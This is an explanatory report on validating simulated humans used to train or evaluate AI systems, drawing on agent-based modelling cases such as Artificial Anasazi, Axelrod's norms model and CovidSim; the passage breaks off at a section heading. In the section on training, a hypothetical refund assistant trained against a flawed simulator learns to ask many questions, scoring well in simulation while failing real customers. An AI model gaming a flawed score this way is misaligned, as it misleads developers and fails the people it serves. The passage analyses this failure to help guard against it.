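# Validating simulated humans before using them to train or evaluate AI systems

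## What it means to validate a simulated person

A simulated human is a program that stands in for a person. Social scientists have written such programs for decades to study how crowds, markets and neighborhoods behave. AI developers now use them too, because recruiting real people is slow and expensive. A user simulator plays the user in a conversation with an AI system. A simulated annotator rates or compares a system's outputs. A simulated red-teamer tests a system by playing a person who tries to make it behave badly. Validating a simulated human means checking whether it resembles the people it replaces closely enough for a stated purpose.

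### Written rules and language models

The older kind of simulated person follows written rules. In an agent-based model, many of these simulated people act and interact, and group patterns result. *Verifying and Validating Simulations* (David, Fachada and Rosa, 2017) explains how modelers check their work using a small example, the model of cultural influence that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1997. Axelrod placed actors on a grid and gave each a "culture" of five features, each of which can take several values. At every step, the program picks an actor and one of its neighbors. The chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they already agree, so three matching features out of five give a chance of 3/5. If they interact, the actor copies one of the neighbor's features that differs from its own. After many steps, this copying settles the grid into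 regions of uniform culture, though Axelrod wrote no rule for forming them. The borders then stay fixed because the actors on either side have no features in common and so can't interact.

The newer simulated people are language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. For example, a shop might want to test an AI assistant that handles refunds. A developer writes a short description of a customer who bought a jacket in the wrong size, wants her money back, cannot find the order number and has little patience. Each time the assistant sends a message, a second program passes it to a language model along with the description, then sends the model's reply back to the assistant. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) describes the same kind of connection inside an agent-based model, where the agent-based part sends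 a request and the language model returns text. This lets the simulated people talk to each other, whereas Axelrod's could only copy features.

The developer gets a customer who can respond to anything the assistant writes, but nobody can look up how she decides. Readers can find the 3/5 in Axelrod's code and dispute it, but "little patience" has no number they can inspect.

### Verification, calibration and validation

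Modelers separate validation from verification, which means checking that the program does what its designer intended. Anzola, in *The Theory-Practice Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations*, quotes the computer scientist Osman Balci as saying that verification deals with "building the model right" and validation with "building the right model". If Axelrod had meant the program to run through all the actors and it ran through only half, that would be a failure of verification, even if the regions looked lifelike.

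Whether a program contains an error therefore depends on what someone intended it to do. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, give the example of a computer that subtracts 0.4 and then 0.2 from 0.6 and gets a number slightly below zero. That is an error if the modeler wanted ordinary arithmetic, but not if the modeler wanted the standard rules by which computers round decimal numbers. A developer can verify that the jacket customer's description reached the language model and that the second program did not drop any messages. Verifying that the customer has "little patience" is harder, because the developer probably never decided how much patience that is.

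Anzola takes this sort of difficulty as a reason to give up the division between verification and validation. He argues that turning an idea about people into a program already involves choices about how to represent people, so what modelers call verification has empirical content and belongs under validation. Only the technical part, such as removing bugs, would remain separate. His argument concerns rule-based models, but it seems at least as strong for a simulated customer specified entirely by a paragraph of English. The distinction is still useful in practice because when a simulated customer behaves oddly, someone has to find out whether the software failed or the description was poor.

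Calibrating a simulator means adjusting its settings so that its output fits data. A modeler might raise or lower the chance that a simulated customer gives up until the share who give up matches the shop's records. (Statistical calibration instead leaves the simulator alone and corrects the estimates drawn from it.) Calibration narrows the range of worlds that a simulator could represent, but Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum (2007) warn in *A Critical Guide to Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics* that it draws modelers toward variables with ready data and away from things like people's mental models, which are hard to observe and may matter more.

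### Accurate enough, for a purpose, over a range

The most useful definition for this report comes from *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013), which says a simulator has operational validity if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose over the domain in which people intend to apply it. Validity therefore always depends on a purpose and a domain. Axelrod's model illustrates a mechanism, so it would be odd to fault it for failing to predict the dialects of a particular valley. A simulator that a shop uses to decide whether to release an assistant has to meet a different standard.

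The definition can be put as an inequality. Let *c* be a set of conditions, S(*c*) the simulator's average output under those conditions, R(*c*) the average with real people, and *d* the largest difference that the purpose can tolerate. The simulator is valid for that output if

|S(*c*) − R(*c*)| ≤ *d* for every *c* in the intended domain.

Say the shop wants to know what share of refund conversations end with the correct refund, and can accept an error of three percentage points. If the assistant succeeds with 74 percent of real customers and 72 percent of simulated ones, the simulator is valid for those customers and that question. Customer satisfaction needs a separate check, as do customers with several open orders if they belong to the domain. According to Sargent, a model is invalid if it fails under one set of conditions, but success under many sets does not guarantee that it is valid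 everywhere else in the domain. A purpose that depends on unusual customers requires comparing variances or whole distributions, not just averages.

Sargent wants modelers to decide how accurate a model must be before they start building it, or very soon after. Otherwise they may be tempted to conclude that whatever accuracy it reached is enough. But in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2015), he admits that how to determine the minimum accuracy for a purpose has received little attention.

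An ordinary significance test assumes that the model is valid and rejects it only on strong evidence, so an inaccurate simulator is more likely to pass when real data is scarce. With 40 real conversations and a success rate of 74 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so a simulator that is wrong by ten points would usually pass. Sargent calls the probability of accepting an invalid model the "model user's risk", says that modelers must keep it small, and recommends a test built around the tolerated range of error. He also prefers that the model's users make the final decision about validity instead of its developers, or that an independent group does so for large or high-risk projects.

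The definition is older than language models, but it does not depend on how the simulated people work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) applies Sargent's framework to a simulation with language-model actors and adds checks of whether those actors behave coherently.

### The modelers' tests

No agreed procedure exists for establishing validity, as Collins, Koehler and Lynch (2024) state in *Methods That Support the Validation of Agent-Based Models*. *Towards Standardizing Validation Practices in Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) reviews 17 approaches and sorts them by the data they require and the kinds of simulation they suit. It then proposes a framework that recommends methods for validating the individual agents, the model as a whole and its output. In practice, modelers combine several methods because each leaves some questions about validity unanswered.

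The easiest check is face validity, in which people who know the subject judge whether the simulator seems plausible. In a stricter version, the Turing test, they try to tell its output from records of the real thing. Inspection catches gross mistakes early, but it is a poor guide to quantities and a worse one to situations nobody has seen yet. TU Delft's lecture slides *Validation and model use* list some of the reasons: experts may understand what has happened but not what may happen, they may guess at how a model works, and modelers may choose experts who already agree with them. Language models make the problem worse because they write fluent, plausible messages whether or not their decisions resemble a customer's. Yet 15 of the 35 studies in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of simulated societies, relied on subjective judgment alone.

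A modeler can also check the parts of a model. Tesfatsion's *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models* distinguishes a model's inputs from the processes inside it. For the refund simulator, an input is the share of customers who have lost their order number, which the shop can count. A process is how a customer reacts to a question she cannot answer, which the shop could study by watching real customers. Modelers also try extreme settings. If they cut off nearly all interaction in Axelrod's model and culture keeps spreading, something is wrong. Fagiolo and colleagues suggest that modelers include only decision rules supported by experiments or other evidence, though they concede that this requires very detailed data about individuals. Even then, a model can be wrong as a whole when its parts are sound. A modeler cannot tell how many regions will form just by looking at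 a correct rule for how two neighbors influence each other. A language model has no such rule to examine, so a developer can only sample its reactions.

Comparing a simulator with data that were not used to fit it is a harder test. A simulator with enough adjustable settings can reproduce almost any record, so its fit to the data used to choose those settings is weak evidence. Modelers therefore build the simulator on one part of the data and test it on the rest, or make a prediction and wait for the outcome. This separation is easily lost. Galán and colleagues point out that modelers often respond to a mismatch with the data by looking for mistakes in the program, and that they rarely document this. After a few such rounds, the withheld data have helped to shape the model.

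Withheld data also usually come from the same circumstances as the rest. Fagiolo and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who criticized the forecasting models of his time because people look ahead and adjust when conditions change, so a relationship that held under the old conditions may fail under new ones. A simulator can pass a test on withheld conversations with last year's assistant and still be wrong about how customers will react to a different one.

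### Why different rules produce the same pattern

Matching recorded data, even data withheld while building the simulation, does not establish that the simulated people behave as they do for the right reasons, because many combinations of individual behavior produce the same group pattern.

Suppose the refund assistant always asks one question, for the order number, and 30 percent of real customers give up at that point. A modeler could match this record exactly with either of two simulated populations. In one, every customer has a 30 percent chance of giving up at each question. In the other, 30 percent of customers give up at the first question and the rest answer every question, however many there are.

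The two kinds of customer differ when the assistant asks two questions. By the end, 51 percent of the coin-flip customers have left (30 percent, then 30 percent of the remaining 70), compared with 30 percent of the two-type customers. Such differences are a reason to test a simulation against several patterns at once. Fagiolo and colleagues argue that jointly reproducing a large enough set of regularities can rule out many of the processes that would reproduce any one of them. They cite a labor market model, which Fagiolo had built with other colleagues, that reproduced unemployment's relationships with job vacancies, output, and wages all at once. The patterns also have to be hard to reproduce. Many different processes yield the typical distribution of firm sizes, in which a few firms are enormous and most are small, so reproducing it is weak evidence for a model.

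More patterns of the same kind may not settle the matter, however. Suppose each customer has a fixed patience for questions: 30 percent tolerate none, 21 percent tolerate one, 14.7 percent tolerate two, and so on. At every question, exactly as many of them leave as in the coin-flip population, where each customer has a 30 percent chance of leaving at each question. The two populations therefore can't be distinguished by counting departures, however long the conversations. That would take a different kind of data, such as records of returning customers, because a fixed-patience customer leaves at the same point each time.

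David and colleagues say that whenever one model explains a record, some other model will explain it differently. Graebner (2018), in *How to Relate Models to Reality?*, borrows two relevant terms from the philosophy of science. A model is dynamically sufficient if it can reproduce the patterns of its target, and mechanistically adequate if it represents the mechanism that produces them. How much mechanistic adequacy matters depends on the model's purpose. Any of the three populations will do for forecasting departures from an assistant that asks one question, but the choice between them matters once somebody changes the assistant.

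### Sensitivity analysis and artifacts

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeler changes the simulator's settings and observes how the output changes. Two runs with identical settings differ by chance, so Fagiolo and colleagues describe repeating each configuration many times and comparing the resulting distributions across different settings and starting conditions. Changing one setting at a time is simple but misses cases in which two settings matter only in combination. For the jacket customer, the settings to vary would include the wording of her description and the choice of language model. A stable result is reassuring about the simulator's internal workings, but it is not evidence of accuracy, since a simulator can give the same wrong answer under every setting.

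The method is best at exposing artifacts. Galán and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into core ones, which the modeler considers important for the model's purpose, and accessory ones, which are there only because the program will not run without them. An artifact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeler believes makes no difference. In their example, a modeler who wants to study how neighbors influence each other has to put the neighbors somewhere, and commonly uses a grid of square cells. If the result disappears when the cells are hexagons, the squares helped produce it, so it is not a finding about how neighbors influence each other. The program does exactly what the modeler wrote, but the modeler is mistaken about which part of it is responsible for the result.

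A simulator artifact, defined broadly enough to cover language models, is any result or behavior that comes from an incidental feature of the simulator rather than from the people it represents. Rule-based models at least have their accessory assumptions written in the code. A customer simulated by a language model has many that no one chose, such as the model's habitual politeness, its usual message length, or its readiness to accept an apology. A developer can vary the customer's description and swap the model, but cannot list everything that might need varying.

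### Replication, null models and the human ceiling

In a replication, a second team rebuilds the model from its published description and compares results. David and colleagues report three standards of agreement, which the modeler Robert Axtell and his colleagues proposed in 1996. Numerical identity requires exactly the same figures, which is rarely attainable in models that involve chance. Distributional equivalence requires that statistical tests cannot distinguish the two sets of results. Relational alignment requires only that the outputs respond to changes in the inputs in similar ways. A successful replication makes it more likely that the description is complete and that the results do not depend on one team's software. It does not show that the simulated people behave like real ones, because both teams could build the same inaccurate model.

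Comparing a simulator with a null model, a deliberately simple alternative, guards against crediting details that contribute nothing. Fagiolo and colleagues make a related point that models with too many adjustable parts may explain little more than a random walk, a series that moves up or down by chance. Suppose 80 percent of real customers accept store credit instead of a refund. A single line of code that always predicts "accepts" is right 80 percent of the time. If a simulated customer with an elaborate biography is right 78 percent of the time, the biography has not yet been shown to improve on that simple rule. Beating the null model shows that some of the detail is useful, but not which part, and a weak null model is easy to beat.

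The upper benchmark is the human ceiling, which is how closely one group of people matches another. A second sample of real customers would not reproduce the first exactly. If two groups of customers differ by four percentage points in how often they accept store credit, a simulator that comes within four points of one group has done as well as can be expected. A figure such as "85 percent agreement" is nearly impossible to interpret without a null model and a human ceiling.

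### Measuring a system and training one

AI developers use simulated humans to evaluate systems and to train them. In evaluation, developers use the simulator to measure a system that stays fixed. For example, a shop might run its assistant against a thousand simulated customers and record the success rate. In training, the simulator is the environment in which the system learns, so the system changes in response to it.

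Such training usually uses reinforcement learning. Over many rounds, the system acts and receives a numerical score for the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behavior more frequent. What the resulting system does in each situation is called its policy. A policy's sim-to-real gap is the difference between its results with the simulator and its results with real people.

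Evaluation requires a small gap only for the one policy being tested or the few being compared. Sometimes it requires even less, because if the simulator inflates two assistants' scores by the same five points, the better one still scores higher. Training searches through many policies and keeps the ones that score best, so the gap has to be small for every policy the search might reach, including those that nobody considered when validating the simulator. In Sargent's terms, training moves the system through the domain of application and may move it outside the part that anyone has checked.

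Suppose the real refund customers are coin-flip customers, while the simulator consists of two-type customers. The current assistant asks one question, and 70 percent of conversations continue to the end both in the simulator and with real people. The sim-to-real gap is zero, so the simulator is perfect for measuring this assistant.

The shop then trains a new assistant against the same simulator. The score rewards completed conversations and adds a small bonus for each further question that confirms a detail, since confirmations prevent mistaken refunds. A simulated customer who answers the first question will answer all the others, so extra questions never lower the completion rate. Training therefore favors an assistant that asks many questions, perhaps ten. Its completion rate is still 70 percent with simulated customers, but with real ones it is 0.7^10, or just under 3 percent. This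 is called simulator exploitation, where training finds behavior that scores well only because the simulator is wrong, and it also happens in practice. More conversations with the old assistant would not have exposed the flaw, because that assistant never asked a second question.

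## Two classic simulations that other researchers rebuilt

The refund simulator and its hidden flaw were invented, but two well-known agent-based models had similar flaws. One simulated an ancient farming society, and the other simulated how people come to enforce rules. The original results of both looked convincing, and the flaws appeared only when other researchers rebuilt the programs and ran them in ways the designers had not.

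### Households in Long House Valley

*Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) describes a simulation of Long House Valley, a 96-square-kilometer area in northeastern Arizona. The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, farmed maize there until they abandoned the valley around the year 1300. Researchers can compare the simulation, usually called Artificial Anasazi, with estimates of how many households lived in the valley in each year from 800 onward. These estimates come from archaeologists' surveys of the valley's dwellings. The team counted five surface rooms or one pithouse as one household and assumed that each household had five members.

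The team estimated the food supply from physical evidence. Tree rings gave a drought index for every year, while sediments and pollen recorded slower changes in groundwater. The team knew how the drought index related to crop yields in southwestern Colorado, and used that relationship to estimate how many kilograms of maize each hectare of the valley could have produced each year.

A simulated household needs 800 kg of maize a year and can store up to two years' supply. Every spring it adds its stored grain to the harvest it expects, based on last year's. If the total won't last through the coming year, the household takes the nearest plot that nobody farms or lives on and that should yield enough. If there is no such plot, it leaves the valley. Otherwise it settles close to the new plot, on less productive land and as near to water as possible. Once a daughter is old enough to marry, a household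 has about a one in eight chance each year of producing a new household. Households dissolve when they are around 30 years old.

An earlier version of the model had produced far too many households. When the team changed the household settings to bring the number down, the population collapsed too early. The 2002 version had eight adjustable settings. Six set lower and upper limits on the age at which a household dissolves, the age at which it stops producing new households, and its yearly chance of producing one. Each household drew its own values from within these limits. The other two settings were the average harvest, as a fraction of the reconstructed yield, and how much harvests varied. The team then searched for the combination that brought the simulated household counts closest to the archaeological ones.

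"Closest" depends on how one adds up the errors, and the team tried three ways. Let X<sub>s</sub>(t) be the simulated number of households in year t and X<sub>h</sub>(t) the historical number. Then

L1 = Σ |X<sub>s</sub>(t) − X<sub>h</sub>(t)|

is the sum of the yearly errors. L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and L∞ is the largest single error. Suppose one simulation is wrong by 10 households in each of 50 years, and another is wrong by 100 households in each of 5 years. Both have an L1 of 500, but their L2 scores are about 71 and 224, so L2 favors the simulation with many small errors.

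The best runs followed the record closely whichever measure the team used. They had too few households in the first two centuries and somewhat too many just after 1100, but the population grew, shrank and moved north at roughly the same times as the real one. *Life with the artificial Anasazi* (Diamond, 2002), a commentary in *Nature*, plotted the actual and modelled numbers together for a wider scientific audience. The largest disagreement came after 1300, when the real valley was empty but the simulated one could still feed a reduced population. Axtell and colleagues inferred that the environment alone did not drive everyone out and that social causes must have drawn or pushed the rest away.

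Their own fitted values make it doubtful that differences among households were crucial to the model's accuracy, as they also claimed. In the settings with the best average L1 score over 15 runs, the lower and upper limits for the chance of producing a new household were both 0.125, so every household had the same chance. The limits were only two years apart for the end of fertility and six years apart for the age at dissolution. The harvest settings had changed much more since the earlier version, with the average falling from 1.00 to 0.60 and the variance rising from 0.1 to 0.4.

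### Taking the households out

In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model and compared it with a null model that keeps the reconstructed food supply but leaves out the households and their moves, marriages and deaths. The null model estimates each year's population as the valley's carrying capacity, which is the number of plots that yield enough maize for one household. Janssen found that the original model's success depended on the two settings that adjust carrying capacity, and that household behavior contributed "only a modest improvement" over the null model.

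A short calculation shows why those two settings matter so much. In the rebuilt model, a plot's basic yield is

yield = y × q × a,

where y is the standard yield for that part of the valley in that year's weather, q is the quality of the particular plot, and a is the average harvest setting. Dekker (2014), in *Artificial Anasazi revisited*, published the code of a simplified version in which q comes from a bell curve centered on 1, with the variability setting as its standard deviation. In an ordinary year, y is 821 kg in the northern valley. With the earlier settings (a = 1, variability 0.1), a plot there can feed a household if q is at least 800/821, or 0.97, and about 60 percent of plots are that good. With the settings that Axtell and colleagues fitted (a = 0.6, variability 0.4), q has to reach 1.62, and about 6 percent of plots qualify. The same arithmetic for drier and wetter years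 gives these shares:

| Year in the northern valley | Standard yield | Plots that can feed a household, earlier settings | Plots that can feed a household, fitted settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately dry | 719 kg | 13% | 2% |
| Ordinary | 821 kg | 60% | 6% |
| Moderately wet | 988 kg | 97% | 19% |

The fitted settings lower the population ceiling about tenfold in an ordinary year, which corrects the earlier version's overpopulation. The ceiling also rises and falls with the drought index before any household makes a decision.

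The number of simulated households grows until it reaches the ceiling. In Janssen's best calibration, a household can produce new ones between the ages of 16 and 34, with a chance of 0.155 each year, so a household that always finds enough food produces nearly three new ones on average. A population that almost triples in a generation soon uses up the good plots, and from then on its size depends mostly on how many good plots there are. The calibrations fit this explanation, because the model did best with nearly the same settings with or without households. According to the tables in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, the full model did best with an average harvest of 0.56, and the household-free model, calibrated separately, did best with 0.56 under L2 and 0.54 under L1. The best variance was 0.4 in every calibration.

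Axtell and colleagues could have run this test, since they already had the yearly yields. It would have changed how much credit they gave their simulated households but not their conclusion about the abandonment, which depends only on the food supply and the archaeological counts. That conclusion holds up fairly well. The team fitted the model to a period that included 50 years when the valley was empty, which should have lowered the harvest settings, yet the simulated valley could still feed people after 1300.

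An even simpler null model ignores the food supply too. It is a straight line fitted to the archaeological household counts for 800 to 1299, which Dekker's code lists year by year. The line rises from 14 households to 194, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 27 households, compared with an average of 104 households in the valley. Part of the resemblance between the simulated and archaeological curves is therefore just growth, so the main evidence for a simulation is how well it reproduces departures from the trend, such as the fall from 216 households in 1269 to 56 in 1299.

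A simulation should earn no credit for matching certain sudden changes in the household count. The count rises from 7 to 28 in the year 850 and from 95 to 134 in 1050, then falls from 153 to 116 in 1150. Sudden changes in such round years probably come from how archaeologists dated the dwellings, so a simulation that reproduced them would be fitting the dating method. The human ceiling for this model would be the agreement between two independent surveys of the valley.

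Janssen's comparison covers only the number of households, so the household rules might still help the model reproduce where people lived. Axtell and colleagues judged that mostly by comparing maps, and they said that the accuracy of the simulated locations varied from year to year. The northward movement needs its own null model, which could be a map of the plots that yield enough maize in each century. Most of the land that could still support farming after 1270 was in the north, so such a map might show much of the same movement.

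### What rebuilding the valley turned up

Anyone rebuilding a program has to settle every detail, and the published description left several unclear. Axtell and colleagues' tables give a daughter's age when her household splits as 15 in one table entry and 16 in another. The maximum distance between home and field is 1 km in the list of rules and 1.6 km in the list of settings. The description suggests that households consume grain monthly, but the code works in whole years, and Janssen followed the code.

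The rebuilt version's map wraps around by default, according to a user on the discussion page for CoMSES's *Artificial Anasazi 1.1.0*, the release of Janssen's code in an online library of models. A household at the western edge can then treat a plot at the eastern edge as close by, although the real valley lies between them. According to a comment in Dekker's code, its distance calculations assume a map that does not wrap. Running the program with wrapping on and off would show whether this affects the results.

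In *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, Gunaratne, Garibay and Dang (2018) questioned the rule that households take the nearest adequate plot and had a computer search for better rules. It built them from nine considerations, including distance, soil quality and the presence of neighbors, and from four assumptions about whose knowledge of the valley a household could use. In each of 20 searches, the computer evolved a population of 50 rules over 100 generations, recombining those that produced household counts closest to the record. The other settings varied by up to 5 percent so that a rule could not succeed just by fitting one calibration. The best rules preferred good soil, combined with either nearby neighbors or a move to another zone of the valley. The fit even improved when households chose plots farther from the one that had failed.

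Gunaratne and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the assumption that households chose plots by closeness alone. That seems too strong, because their searches could cover up to 100,000 rules on a single series of counts, and Janssen had already found that this series depends little on what households do. The searches do show that the model could fit the counts without the nearest-plot rule, so the good fit was not evidence for that rule. A better test of any rule would be to choose it using the years before, say, 1100 and then score it on the years after.

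### Boldness, vengefulness and punishment

Robert Axelrod, whose later model of culture appeared in the previous section, published a model of norms in 1986. He wanted to know how a group can keep up a rule when punishing people who break it leaves the punisher worse off. The model had no historical record to match. It became influential, and Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt it in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

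The model has 20 simulated people. Each has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness, both set to one of eight values from 0 to 1. Everyone in turn gets an opportunity to defect, which earns them 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the 19 others. The program first draws a random probability S that any given other person will see the defection, and the person defects if their boldness is greater than S. Anyone who sees it punishes the defector with a probability equal to their own vengefulness. For each punishment, the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

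After four rounds, the program replaces the population. People who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and everyone else leaves one. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping when copied, so new combinations keep appearing.

In this version, punishing others mostly loses people points, so vengeful people tend to leave fewer copies. As they disappear, bold people start to score higher and the norm collapses. Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations, saw three different outcomes, and concluded that the norm would be collapsed most of the time. Galán and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times, for up to a million generations, and confirmed his conclusion.

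Axelrod then added a metanorm, his term for punishing people who fail to punish. If someone sees a defection and lets it pass, each of the 18 remaining people may notice, again with probability S. Those who notice punish the bystander with a probability equal to their vengefulness, the same trait that governs punishment of defectors. As before, the person punished loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations, and this time the norm took hold in all five. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections "if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

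### After the hundredth generation

Galán and Izquierdo also ran the metanorms model 1,000 times. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found. But as the runs continued toward a million generations, the norm usually collapsed. More runs of the original length would have made the wrong conclusion look more secure, because they were too short to show the collapse.

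Galán and Izquierdo also worked out mathematically why the norm is fragile. A defector gains 3 points while each of the others loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. If everyone is fully vengeful, the defector also loses an average of 9 × 19 × S = 171S points to punishment, while each of the others loses an average of 2S by punishing, so the defector falls back by 169S relative to them. Defecting therefore puts a player ahead only if S is below 4/169, about 2.4 percent, which is exactly the level of boldness in Galán and Izquierdo's stable state with the norm in place.

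Hardly anybody sees the defections that remain at that level. A person who sees one can avoid losing 2 points by ignoring it, but will lose 9 points for each of the 18 others who notices, or 9 × 18 × S = 162S points on average. If S is below about 1 in 80, ignoring the defection is better. Vengefulness can then decline, which makes ignoring defections even safer, and eventually boldness becomes advantageous again.

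Boldness can also fall to zero in the program, since the two lowest levels are 0 and 1/7. If everyone's boldness is zero, nobody defects and everyone scores the same, so vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's success and drifts randomly. A mutation may then produce a bold person when few people are still inclined to punish.

Axelrod's qualification about initial conditions fails for a more general reason. Any digit can flip during copying, so the population can get from any combination of traits to any other. The share of time the model spends in each state over the long run therefore does not depend on where it started. Favorable initial conditions can delay the collapse in Axelrod's version, but they can't prevent it. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a later mathematical analysis, points out that the starting point would matter if the mutation rate were zero, because a population of identical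 people would then stay as it was forever. The argument from mutation does not need a computer, whereas running a million generations a thousand times was out of reach in 1986, as Galán and Izquierdo acknowledge.

### Small changes with large effects

Axelrod's result depends heavily on the payoffs he chose. In one round, a person can gain 3 points by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others, because they can be punished for it up to 342 times and lose 9 points each time. When Galán and Izquierdo divided both metanorm payoffs by ten, the norm collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed. They consider the smaller payoffs more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer rarely grumble as much at colleagues who didn't complain.

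Raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost all runs. By the same arithmetic, defecting is now worthwhile when S is below 11/169, about 6.5 percent. More of the remaining defections are visible, so bystanders who ignore them are more likely to be caught, which keeps vengefulness high. In this model, then, a norm can be easier to maintain when people have more reason to break it. With a tenth of Axelrod's mutation rate, the norm collapsed much sooner, because bold people appeared less often and vengefulness had more time to drift between defections.

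Axelrod needed successful behavior to spread, and his standard-deviation rule for copying people was one way to program that. Galán and Izquierdo tried three other rules that express the same idea. One repeatedly picks two people at random and copies the one with the higher score. Under that rule, the norm collapsed quickly and then stayed collapsed almost all the time. The alternative rules make who gets copied more random, so vengefulness drifts further. Axelrod's description is also ambiguous about what happens when everyone has the same score, and Galán and Izquierdo note that handling this case differently can significantly change the long-run results.

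Axelrod's result was therefore partly an artifact of his copying rule. A sensitivity analysis would have exposed the problem if it had varied this rule as well as the numerical settings. Modelers can easily overlook such rules because they tend to vary only the numbers they have listed as parameters.

### Illustration and prediction

Modelers often defend simulations like these as illustrations of a mechanism rather than predictions. Axelrod claimed that metanorms *can* prevent defections, and one run in which they do so for 100 generations is an example. One could also object that the model's long-run behavior is irrelevant because no society stays the same for a million generations. Galán and Izquierdo reply that the model does not specify how long a generation lasts in real time, so nobody can tell whether 100 generations is short or long in the life of a society.

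The defense works against the complaint that Axelrod's model fails to forecast any actual norm. It works less well for the claim that metanorms sustain cooperation in the model, because an illustration of a mechanism has to get its result from that mechanism. Under a different and equally reasonable copying rule, cooperation disappears even with the metanorm in place. The model still supports the narrower claim that metanorms can delay collapse for a while, and for much longer if people break the norm often enough to keep the punishers active.

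Axtell and colleagues wanted their model to explain a particular history, which they defined as specifying agents that generate it. By that standard, they concluded that their "strictly environmental account" went a long way toward explaining what happened in the valley. Janssen's null model generates much of the same population curve without agents, which is a problem for their definition. It still supports the environmental account, because the reconstructed food supply largely accounts for the curve.

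Readers may also use a model in ways its designers did not test. The journalist Jonathan Rauch (2002) covered the Anasazi work in *Seeing Around Corners*, an article in *The Atlantic*. The article's introduction said that artificial societies would probably never let anyone foresee the future in detail, but might show what kinds of events to expect and where to intervene. But the Brookings Institution, where Axtell and Epstein worked, summarized the article as presenting a method for predicting the outcomes of particular policy interventions.

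That is a much more demanding purpose. Suppose someone used Artificial Anasazi to predict what would have happened if households could store three years' grain instead of two. The carrying capacity calculation doesn't include storage, so its result would be the same either way. The full model would produce a definite prediction, but it would depend on the household rules, and the model's close match with the archaeological record is hardly any evidence that those rules are right.

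## Pandemic models and the people in them

In March 2020, the British government had to choose among restrictions it had never tried. Part of its advice came from CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used CovidSim to estimate that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting the elderly would still leave about 250,000 deaths. If everyone also reduced their contacts and schools closed, the total over two years would be between 8,700 and 51,000, depending on when the measures were switched on and off. The government published the report as *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* and called it the best assessment of the evidence at the time of writing.

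### How the simulated people meet and infect one another

The Imperial team adapted CovidSim from a model built to plan for an influenza pandemic. The program first creates a population by spreading people over a detailed map of population density and grouping them into households that match the census. It then assigns them to schools and workplaces of realistic sizes, using data on commuting distances to decide who works where.

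The virus passes between people who meet at home, at school, at work or in the wider community. People meet at random in the community, with a probability that depends on how far apart they are. The team doubled the contact rate in schools because this reproduced the share of children who had caught influenza in earlier pandemics. With these settings, about a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community.

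At the start, when nobody is immune, each infected person infects an average of 2.4 others. Epidemiologists call this number R0. The team also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. Some people are far more infectious than others, and those with symptoms are 50 percent more infectious than those without. The team adjusted the number of early infections until simulated deaths matched recorded deaths up to 14 March.

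Ferguson and colleagues describe no rule by which a simulated person notices the epidemic and becomes more careful. People change their behavior when a measure comes into force, by an amount that the team chose in advance:

| Measure | Assumed change in contacts | Who complies |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate for 7 days | 75% fewer outside the household | 70% of households |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days | 75% fewer in the community, twice as many at home | 50% of households |
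| People over 70 keep their distance | 50% fewer at work, 25% more at home, 75% fewer elsewhere | 75% |
| Everyone keeps their distance | 75% fewer in the community, 25% fewer at work, 25% more at home | All households |
| Schools and most universities close | 50% more at home for students' families, 25% more in the community | Not applicable |

The compliance rates matter as much as the contact reductions, because the model in effect multiplies the two. If 70 percent of people with symptoms cut their outside contacts by 75 percent, the average cut is 52.5 percent. If only 40 percent comply, the average cut falls to 30 percent. The team also assumed that only two thirds of infected people have symptoms clear enough for them to isolate, which lowers the average cut across everyone infected from 52.5 to 35 percent.

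Ferguson and colleagues call their assumptions about the measures "plausible and largely conservative", by which they mean pessimistic. They checked the model's contact patterns against surveys of how people mix and its intervention effects against earlier epidemiological studies. But they calibrated the model to deaths from before the national restrictions, so they could not use those deaths to estimate how many British households would obey the restrictions.

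### The dispute over the code

Much of the public argument about CovidSim concerned its programming. The Imperial team did not release the code immediately, and when software engineers saw it, some called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). Other researchers could settle part of this verification question by running the program.

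Stephen Eglen of Cambridge reran the model's code for Codecheck, a service he had co-founded to rerun the programs behind scientific studies. His certificate, CODECHECK (2020), is dated 29 May. The University of Cambridge reported that most of his numbers differed from the published ones by less than 5 percent and that the main findings were the same. He did not review the epidemiology.

His rerun showed that the results could be reproduced and that the team had copied them down correctly. It could not rule out a mistake that the program repeats every time, or show whether half of all households would really quarantine.

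### Nineteen settings out of 940

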